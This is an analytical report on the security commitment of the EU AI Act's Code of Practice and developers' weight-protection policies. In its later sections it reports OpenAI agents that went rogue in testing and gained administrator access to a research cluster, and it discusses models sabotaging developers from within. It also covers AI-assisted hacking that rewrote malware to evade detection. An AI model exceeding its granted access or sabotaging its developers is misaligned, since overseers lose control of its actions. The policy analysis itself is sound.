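Most of the lists came with named standards. General security had to be in line with ISO/IEC 27001, NIST SP 800-53, SOC 2 (a US framework for auditing service companies' controls) and two EU cybersecurity laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act. For insiders, the draft cited NIST controls PM-12, which calls for a formal insider threat programme, and PS-3, which calls for staff screening.

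The two numerical indicators were the percentage of interfaces and access points with the required controls and the percentage of copies of the weights with all the required protections. A company that knew of 40 copies and had left one on an unprotected test server would have scored 97.5 percent on the second indicator and missed the target. But the indicator would not have counted a copy that nobody had recorded, and such a copy is probably the easiest to steal. The drafters called the indicators preliminary, and they also listed the second one under an unrelated measure on publication.

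The protections applied to every version and copy of a model, from before training until the company deleted or released the weights. A company would have had to protect a partly trained snapshot as strictly as the finished model, even if the public could already download a better model.

### The SL3 goal of March 2025

The third draft, in March, kept SL3 but no longer required signatories to follow RAND's list of measures. Instead, they had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The listed measures became "illustrative examples", and a company could choose others if its defences still met that goal. The drafters said they were responding to feedback about how prescriptive the measures were, and described the new approach as based on outcomes. The SL3 label disappeared four months after this draft.

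The requirement to defend against state attackers became stricter in the same draft. Signatories that "reasonably foresee" threats from attackers at RAND's OC4 level (standard operations by leading states) now had to research and implement defences at SL4 or an equivalent. In December the drafters had only encouraged this, and they gave no reason for the change. The new requirement also fitted badly with the draft's example of a risk tier for cyberattacks, which called for SL4 mitigations that the drafters said "do not yet exist". They offered the example only to illustrate the format of a tier, but a company that foresaw an attack by a state could fairly have asked how it could comply.

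The drafters also broadened the protected assets to "any information critical to the training of the model", such as algorithmic insights, training data and training code. They gave no reason for this change either.

The drafters did explain two smaller changes. They added AI models to the insider threats to account for models that go rogue while a company uses them internally. After participants commented on proportionality, they also let signatories protect riskier models first, for example later checkpoints before earlier ones.

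The third draft dropped the numerical indicators from the whole Code, including the security commitment. The drafters wrote in its drafting plan that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that participants should not expect indicators in the final version. techUK (2025), a British trade body, called this a major change from the second draft.

### The final text of July 2025

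The second and third drafts included explanations of what had changed, but the final chapter has none, so readers can only infer the reasons for the changes between March and July.

Samwald and colleagues replaced the SL3 label with a definition of the outside attackers that is almost the same as RAND's OC3. They may have wanted a self-contained text. Their principles in the earlier drafts included "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", and SL3 is arguably such a term, because readers have to consult RAND's report to learn what it means. RAND could also revise that report after companies had signed the Code. Some companies may also have objected to the label, but the drafts contain no evidence of this.

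The drafters also removed the duty to reach SL4. A signatory's Security Goal must instead cover "other expected threat actors", with no level attached. The drafting history matters to the dispute over whether signatories must name states. In March, the drafters used "reasonably foresee" for this question, and by July they had dropped it. That supports the looser reading, on which each signatory decides which attackers it expects. But the drafters also made expected attackers part of the minimum that every goal must cover. The removal of "reasonably foresee" is probably the stronger evidence of what they intended, though the drafts have no legal force.

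The security commitment no longer mentions algorithmic insights, training code or the other associated assets. The drafters may have removed them because Article 55 of the AI Act requires protection for the model and its physical infrastructure but does not mention training methods. Commitment 6 now follows that wording closely. However, Recital 115 does mention algorithms, so the Act did not require their removal.

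The final glossary's definition of exfiltration is almost identical to the one in the third draft and still includes the phrase "associated assets". The security commitment in the third draft, published in March, defined that phrase, but the final version does not. A signatory deciding whether to report stolen training code could reasonably use the March definition, though another could argue that the drafters deleted it on purpose.

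Two other definitions, both in the glossary of the third draft, would have settled questions that are now open. One defined unreleased weights as those that "the Signatory" had not made public, so the duty to protect them would have continued even if a thief posted them online. The other defined secure deletion as deletion from all devices so that nobody could retrieve or reconstruct the weights. The final wording improves on the third draft in one respect, because protection now lasts until the public can download the weights. In the third draft, published in March, it could end with "a decision to release" them, perhaps weeks before publication.

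The exemption for less capable models is new in the final text. The March draft only let companies protect riskier models first. Both changes reduce the work of securing models that thieves are less likely to want, so the comments on proportionality may have prompted the exemption too, but no document confirms this.

The drafters also removed the named cybersecurity standards, leaving only the general reference to international standards in the recitals. Removing ISO/IEC 27001 makes little difference, because that standard lets each company choose its own controls. Removing the NIST references matters more, because Appendix 4 requires background checks and training but no formal insider threat programme like the one described in NIST control PM-12.

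### How individual measures changed

Many of the defences in Appendix 4 come from the December list, but the drafters changed their wording and added others.

| Measure | Second draft | Third draft (examples only) | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, as necessary | Regular, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate |
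| Separate machines for weights | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Confidential computing | Once available and practical | If feasible | As appropriate |
| Review of software interfaces | By a security team | By a security team | By a security team, automated tools or both |
| Checks of access permissions | Regular | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Limit on people with direct access to weights | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
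| Sandboxes around models | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Integrity tests for staff | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

The requirement for outside reviews became weaker in each round. In December every signatory needed them, in March they became an example that applied "as necessary", and in July the drafters added the condition about internal expertise. No draft gives a specific reason for this, though the March change was part of the general move away from prescribed measures.

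Other parts of the list became more demanding. The final text added device checks on the network, zero trust architecture and checks for tampered training data. More importantly, it requires signatories to adopt each listed measure or justify a substitute to the AI Office. Under the March draft, a company could have ignored most of the examples without explaining why, as long as its defences met the SL3 goal. The final text therefore restored some of the obligation that the March draft had removed, but left more flexibility than the December draft.

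### Who asked for the changes

The drafters received 354 responses to their survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the third draft. They reported the feedback on security in general terms and did not say who gave it. Participants wanted more concrete mitigations when they commented on the first draft, before December, but objected that the measures were too prescriptive when they commented on the second, before March. The objections may have come from people who were content with the first draft and spoke up only once they saw specific requirements.

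Developers, who would have to pay for the defences, had opportunities to ask for looser rules. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the drafting process, mentions more than ten workshops with model providers and says that all Western developers of frontier models took part. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations could join the working groups, and the drafters planned to invite them to additional workshops for the final round.

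But security researchers also had reason to object to a fixed list. RAND, which took part in the process according to the same talk, had written that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime. A security researcher could therefore have supported moving from the SL3 benchmark to the SL3 goal without wanting weaker protection.

Some participants wrote their own responses, including the trade body ACT (2024) on the first draft and Miles Brundage on the second, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These responses are evidence of what individual participants wanted, but they cannot establish which comments persuaded the drafters to change the security commitment.

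### Whether the requirement became weaker

The drafters mostly reworded the requirement to protect against criminal gangs. The attackers it covers are as strong as before, and a company that was preparing in March 2025 to meet the SL3 goal had no good reason to weaken its plans in July. The phrase "or equivalent" had already allowed the company to use a scale other than RAND's.

The final text's requirement on insider threats is somewhat stronger than the December draft's. It covers AI models and accidental leaks, and adds sandboxes and integrity tests. The lack of a required insider threat programme is a real gap, though a company could hardly meet a serious Security Goal without something similar.

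The final text's requirement on state attackers is weaker than the March draft's, which made SL4 compulsory for companies that could foresee such attacks. Whether it is weaker than the December draft's depends on how one reads "expected". If a company must name the states it has reason to expect, the final text is stricter than the encouragement in the December draft. If the company can choose which states to name, the final text is weaker because it no longer recommends a level.

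The reduction is clearest for training methods and code. All three drafts protected information needed for training, but the final text has no specific measure for keeping it secret. The final text also drops the drafts' protection for models that fall behind an open competitor. This second change is much better justified, because a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one.

Removing the label also made compliance harder to check, even where the defences have to be just as strong. Under the December text, the AI Office could have checked a company against RAND's SL3 list item by item. The Office now has to judge whether the defences as a whole would stop the attackers in the company's Security Goal, and competent reviewers could easily disagree about that.

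## What developers have promised and reported

Signatories do not have to publish the Security Goal they give the AI Office. Outsiders can instead read the safety policies that developers publish voluntarily, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. These policies may differ from what the companies tell the Office. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is not meant to cover every legal obligation, and the company promises to deal with stricter ones in separate documents. Its Security Goal could therefore be more demanding than its public policy.

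Most of the published material consists of companies' promises and their own accounts of their progress. The table compares Anthropic's policy with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Attackers to stop | "Most attackers", including criminal groups, corporate spies and some insiders | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, with stricter levels for AI research |
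| Attackers excluded | States that target the company specifically, about ten very well-resourced non-state groups, and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights | None by name |
| RAND level | SL4, only as a recommendation to the whole industry | "2+", 3 or 4, depending on the capability |
| Trigger for stronger protection | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Severe risk from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation (2+), faster AI research (3), automated AI research (4) |
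| Checks on security | Outside audits, certifications and penetration tests | Penetration tests and other assessments, by unspecified testers |

Anthropic's entries on attackers come from a security standard it wrote in 2025. In its current policy, Anthropic does not repeat the list but promises to maintain or improve the protections that the standard required.

### Anthropic's first use of ASL-3

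In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it had not established whether Opus 4 was that capable. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests. It reserved the right to return to weaker protections if further testing showed they were enough.

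The security part of ASL-3 covers attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. It also covers state hackers who attack many targets at once with known techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by developing new attack methods or recruiting an employee. Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about. It argued that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these excluded groups much more dangerous.

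The ten-person group described in the Code is probably weaker than the non-state groups that ASL-3 excludes, so ASL-3 appears to cover the Code's outside attacker. ASL-3 does not cover all of the insiders the Code describes.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, as well as any insiders a state had compromised. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

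The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines these insiders by their access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has no access, even temporary. An ordinary engineer who maintains these systems would therefore be a sophisticated insider and fall outside the standard, although such engineers are among the people best placed to steal the weights.

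Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. For weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to result from a technique for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. For AI research, it was worried about models sabotaging the company from within, which does not generally require stealing weights.

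The first reason is not fully convincing, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give large numbers of people a model whose safeguards they could remove. The number of people who could misuse the model after a theft therefore depends little on the number of possible thieves. Anthropic could reply that few employees would want to do this, but that is a judgement about its staff and does not limit the harm one of them could cause.

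Before Anthropic signed the Code, it narrowed its ASL-3 standard to leave out some insiders whom the Code's minimum includes, such as senior researchers. Its Security Goal under the Code therefore has to cover them. A signatory that copied the ASL-3 list into its Model Report would not meet the Code's minimum.

### The defences Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic's defences against insiders seem to go further than its ASL-3 standard requires. The company says that an employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and that the permission expires automatically. Appendix 4 of the Code lacks this control, which applies directly to the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic did not report how often the second person refuses.

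Two-person approval was one of more than 100 new controls that Anthropic reported. It described several others in some detail:

- Anthropic limits outbound bandwidth from the environments where the weights are.
- Company devices run only approved software.
- Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature from the person who made them. Claude helps to review routine changes.
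- Partners that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent defences, including insider protections, penetration tests and controls on who can approve access.

The last item matters because the Code has no explicit requirement for the security of cloud hosts. Anthropic also treated attacks through suppliers as one of six main ways attackers could reach its weights. It reported checking outside software and buying hardware only from vetted sellers. A signatory could use these measures to fill the gap on suppliers in Appendix 4.

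The bandwidth limits were less advanced than the other measures, and Anthropic called them "preliminary" and experimental in May 2025. It expected them to become strict enough "over time" that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed. One early benefit was that engineers had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which made unusual transfers easier to detect.

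Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. The figure shows that the company spent money on security, but it does not measure the results.

In October 2024, Anthropic published security plans that it called non-binding. They included a structured insider threat programme, regular sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices, and decoys that reveal intruders. The 2025 report mentions the decoys, but not an insider threat programme for Anthropic's own staff or sweeps of its own offices. The report was not a complete list of controls, so Anthropic may have carried out the other two measures without saying so.

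Outsiders had checked part of this work. Anthropic held several certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, and the auditors who examined its early design for ASL-3 suggested improvements that Anthropic called important but did not describe. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some employees or systems could still get around the new controls when it declared ASL-3 active.

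### The policy rewrite of February 2026

Before 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that, whatever other developers did, it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list alone.

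This division lowered what Anthropic promises about security at the highest capability levels:

| Capability | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | At least ASL-3, for more uses | Roughly RAND SL4 |
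| Automated research in key fields | Research projects on extreme security, and close monitoring of internal work | Roughly RAND SL4, plus controls on employees up to the chief executive |

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped to strengthen its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence over the industry's safety. It also argues that SL4 might not be necessary against a state that had joined a credible safety regime.

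The argument is stronger for stopping development than for securing weights. Better security at one company reduces the danger even if its competitors do nothing, because each stolen model is a separate danger. But a thief who cannot steal Anthropic's model may steal a similar one elsewhere, so the public benefits most when Anthropic has a clear lead over less protected competitors.

Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. If several companies are close together and some have weak security, which may be the most likely situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly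 consider" a pause.

In the rewrite, Anthropic also stopped specifying controls for future safety levels because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to state what kind of argument a developer should be able to make. This makes it harder for outsiders to check what the company has done, as did the similar change between drafts of the Code.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously supports the rewrite. GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company would not keep, and it values the new requirement to publish regular risk reports. But it warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

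The rewrite does not change Anthropic's duties under the Code. However, Anthropic writes its own risk criteria and Security Goal, so it could try to use its argument about competitors when setting those too.

### Anthropic's progress since the rewrite

The new policy requires Anthropic to maintain a public roadmap of safety goals. The company describes them as goals against which it grades itself, not as firm commitments. The record of one security project, in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), shows how this has worked:

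| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| 19 February | It plans to start ambitious security projects by 1 April. The candidates include a small research environment on isolated networks and a study of confidential computing for all its model development |
| 2 April | It has started two projects: the isolated environment, and a way to prove which weights produced an output |
| 5 May | It moves the first deadline for the isolated environment from 15 May to 30 September, and doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years |
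| 19 October | It reports that it has "broadly achieved" the main parts of the project and plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" |

Anthropic attributed the delay to moving staff to more urgent improvements in its everyday security, which is a reasonable explanation. It also disclosed in October that the prototype lacked physical security to match its other protections. Still, the company set the goal, changed the date and judged the result itself. It called the goal "broadly achieved" when it had a prototype and an inventory of controls, and had only begun to put those controls into use.

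The project on model outputs protects against an attacker who could secretly alter a model and use it for sabotage without stealing anything. Anthropic now signs all model output that moves through its internal systems and reported that this had caught one harmless error.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) promises to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but it has not published the full list. The October version adds the physical security of data centres, which matters more as Anthropic builds its own. By 1 January 2027, the company also aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models.

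Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It recommends that the industry adopt roughly SL4 security for models with that capability. Anthropic does not claim that its own main programme of security improvements will reach SL4, and the programme would finish several months after early 2027. The company says it expects to have accomplished most of its goals by the time such models arrive, but that it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

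### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind ties security to its Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes precautions. Since an update announced in February 2025, it has recommended a security level for each threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The April 2026 version introduced level 2+ for models that could cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include background checks, an insider-risk team, sandboxes for untrusted inputs, checks of training data for tampering, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour. Several of these closely resemble measures in Appendix 4.4 of the Code, which may be partly why Google chose them.

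Level 2+ therefore covers roughly the same attackers as the Code's minimum and RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind does not explain how the attackers 2+ should withstand differ from those for SL3. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be capable of a theft at the level of OC3, RAND's category for criminal syndicates. This argument has the same weakness as Anthropic's argument about employees, because the thief and the eventual user can be different people. A criminal syndicate could steal a model and sell copies to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

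The Code leaves less room for such reasoning, because a signatory has to plan for the ten-person gang even if the gang would have no use for a biological weapon. Google signed the Code, so level 2+ satisfies Commitment 6 only if it would stop that gang in practice.

On cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that a very capable model "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It still recommends only level 2+, arguing that defenders could automate their own work, society could adapt after a theft, and stricter security would slow innovation. The AI Office could use this passage if it adopted the strict reading of Measure 6.1, which requires a company to name the attackers it has reason to expect.

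The higher levels apply to AI research. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 once a model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. At that level, it would consider measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. The level 3 trigger is awkward because the company can be sure that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" only after people have worked with it for some time, and a thief would have wanted the weights from the beginning. Google DeepMind reduces this problem with alert thresholds, which are test results that should warn it before a model reaches a critical level.

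The recommendations also have large exceptions. Google DeepMind may accept a lower level if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer used the first exception, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others. The company says its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels. This is plausible given Google's long experience of defending its infrastructure, but it is the company's own assessment.

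It uses RAND's levels only as goals and does not adopt RAND's lists of measures. A statement that a Gemini model has "security level 3" would therefore not mean that Google had implemented the measures RAND lists for SL3.

### OpenAI and other developers

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

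OpenAI's framework lists security controls for High capability, including access management, supply chain security and regular outside audits. The April 2025 version contained no finished security standard for Critical capability, and OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had specified one. As written, this promise was firmer than Anthropic's after the rewrite, because it did not depend on which developer was in the lead. But OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

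During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident is better evidence of how OpenAI's controls worked against its own models than the framework is.

Other developers made shorter promises in 2025. xAI aimed to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Microsoft promised protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for models with high-risk capabilities. Both promises are close to the Code's minimum. Meta planned to let only a few experts access its most dangerous models, and to protect those models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The Code's definition of "appropriate" does not mention commercial practicability, so Meta could find this qualification hard to defend if the AI Office compared its measures with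 the Code's.

### Comparing company policies with the Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety policies and model documentation. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it presents relevant passages from at least five companies.

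The study by Stelling and colleagues is useful evidence against the claim that the Code asked for things no developer had considered, but much weaker evidence that developers already complied. A passage could be relevant even if the company promised less than the measure required. Anthropic's policy, for example, discusses insiders at length but excludes those with the most access. The study also did not set out to judge legal compliance or test whether the companies kept their promises.

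The draft they used also treats security differently from the final text, so a company whose documents matched the draft would have to recheck its defences against Appendix 4.

### What outsiders have checked

Outside assessments of the two most detailed policies are reviews of documents, which can identify a missing promise or a vague trigger but cannot establish whether an intruder could reach the weights. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, welcomes level 2+ as a higher bar for misuse risks but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. GovAI similarly notes that Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

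Certifications provide more direct evidence, because auditors examine a company's records and controls. Of the certifications Anthropic lists, SOC 2 Type 2 is the most informative, because auditors test whether controls worked over a period of time. However, as with ISO 27001, the company largely chooses the controls itself.

Anthropic has also promised outside review of its risk reports, which must describe its security and discuss how effective it is. A full review is required only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewers.

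To ensure independence, the rules for choosing reviewers bar the reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic and its staff from having close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must have experience in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. They do not need experience in defending networks or data centres, so a qualified reviewer might know little about preventing theft of model weights.

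Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own policy, but the review covers procedures, not results. In October 2026 it said it had recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a policy proposal on this by 15 December 2026. Its roadmap does not specify whether the evaluators will examine how it protects its weights.

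## Whether the expectations match the threat from states

The only outside attacker every signatory must plan for is a group of ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million. A state that wants a frontier model can use far more people and money. If the looser reading of "other expected threat actors" is right, a signatory may leave states out of its Security Goal.

### The size of the gap

RAND divides state operations into standard ones (OC4) and the few that the strongest states treat as top priorities (OC5). The figures for working time are based on assumed values of six months for "several months" and three years for "years".

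| | The Code's gang | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Maximum budget | EUR 1 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Working time | 5 person-years | 100 person-years | 3,000 person-years |
| Budget per person | EUR 100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

A standard state operation has about as much money per person as the gang, but it is stronger because it has more people, more time and the advantages of a state. According to RAND, the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a state with that capacity could attack all of them without giving up many other operations. A developer would face an OC5 operation only if its model were among that state's most important targets.

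The budgets also understate what states can do, because a state already has many of the tools that a gang would have to buy or develop for each operation. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. Two such flaws would use up most or all of the gang's money, but a state that had already paid for them could use them again at little extra cost.

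Prices at the top of the market are higher still. Operation Zero, a Russian broker of exploits (ready-made ways to use software flaws), had offered million-dollar bounties for attacks on US software before the US Treasury sanctioned it, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. One purchase at that price would leave the gang with almost nothing for wages. By contrast, RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Even $400 million would pay for 40 operations at the top of the OC4 budget, and North Korea is much poorer than the other states a developer might worry about.

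### What states are known to have taken

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by anyone as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have emerged in 2026.

RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral AI model in 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in, and nothing links either to a state.

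In the clearest prosecuted theft of AI secrets, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centre software to a personal account while working with technology companies in China. The charges did not concern model weights. Ding's guilt is well established, but the role of the Chinese state is less clear. Under US law, a person can commit economic espionage by stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, even without acting on that government's orders.

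Hackers have also broken into companies that develop AI. In early 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about its technology, though not from the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In the Google attack, made public in 2010, the hackers could have altered the company's source code. Google said the attack came from China. The attack predates frontier models, but it is a precedent for an attack on a company that now develops them.

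The most recent official warning is about distillation, or training a model to imitate another model's answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six AI companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation would have given the companies the models' answers but not their weights.

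Anthropic made similar accusations against seven Chinese laboratories the same month. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The exchanges peaked at almost three million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its claims need some caution, although the US agencies' warning supports them. Both accusations are against companies. They are good evidence that Chinese developers want the capabilities of American models, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government is trying to steal weights.

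The lack of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring, because one would expect it even if a state had carefully stolen weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A developer may not notice a theft, and the Code may not oblige it to report one it does notice. A state would also have little reason to reveal its success by releasing the model.

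### Whether a million euros buys more than in 2024

The gang's resources are based on figures that RAND set in 2024. Since then, AI agents have taken over some of the work that the gang's ten professionals would do.

State-linked hackers already use AI in this way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. In September 2026 the company described another campaign, against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, by hackers whose methods matched those of the Russia-based group Midnight Blizzard. According to The Straits Times, these hackers had used AI to build a system that detected when security software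 flagged their malware and rewrote the code until it was no longer flagged. This matters for Appendix 4.5, which relies on such software to find intruders. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which can see what people do with Claude but not necessarily everything that happens on a victim's network.

The best evidence on speed comes from the Hugging Face incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes unnamed people who said OpenAI's agents took hours to carry out a hack that would take even a talented hacker a couple of weeks. If that means one working day instead of ten, ten professionals with such agents could do this part of the job as fast as the 100 people in an OC4 operation could without them.

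That calculation probably exaggerates the danger from criminals, because the agents ran without their usual safeguards and included unreleased OpenAI models. But criminals may not need the newest models. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI security company Tolmo, said his company's agents already got similar results with older ones (Satter, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). Tolmo sells this kind of technology, so Suiche has an interest in the claim. Still, criminals can run open-weight models without anyone's permission, and those were only about four months behind the best closed models in 2026.

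There is similar evidence from controlled tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a company with a good security team. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. That is OpenAI's own judgement of one model, and a gang might never get to use the model without safeguards.

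AI makes only some parts of a theft easier. It can search for software flaws and write convincing phishing emails, but it cannot give a gang legal cover or access to a country's telephone network. It also cannot move files faster than the connection allows, so a strict output limit slows a thief with AI tools as much as one without them. Bribing an engineer or placing a spy still requires people, although AI could help choose the target. AI has therefore probably narrowed the gap between criminals and standard state operations in hacking, but much less in spying and physical break-ins. States can use the same tools, so they may also be pulling further ahead of the defenders.

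Defenders use AI too, but safeguards meant for attackers can block their requests. Business Standard reported that when Hugging Face investigated the attack, proprietary models blocked its requests and it turned to a Chinese model instead.

The Code's definition can accommodate some of this change. The gang has to be comparable to ten experienced professionals, and a professional in late 2026 works with AI agents. The definition does not specify which year's tools to assume. If signatories and the AI Office assume current tools, the minimum level of security rises as the tools improve, but if they assume the tools of 2024, it falls further behind every year. Assuming current tools makes more sense, since a company would gain little from being able to stop only attackers with outdated ones.

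### Whether the minimum is too low

One argument for a higher minimum is that a state could pay for many failed attempts to steal a model's weights and still spend less than the model cost to develop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. An OC4 operation has a budget of up to $10 million, at most 5 percent of that. The same report warns that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

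Some non-state groups could also outspend the gang. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on who might misuse open models, estimates that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. The paper treats anything above $10 million as the level of states and near-state groups. The chapter's rules on chemical weapons are meant to stop groups like this, but a cult with that much money would fall outside the definition of the attacker.

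One reply is that the gang is already a serious opponent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses nearly the same profile, ten people with around $1 million, for a ransomware group seeking payments that average about $100,000. Companies that could reliably stop such a group would be better protected than most. They would also prevent states from buying the weights from criminals instead of stealing them themselves. Such a trade is plausible, because according to MeriTalk the US Treasury found that Operation Zero had sold stolen tools and looked for buyers among foreign intelligence services. But this reply only justifies including the gang in the minimum, not leaving states out.

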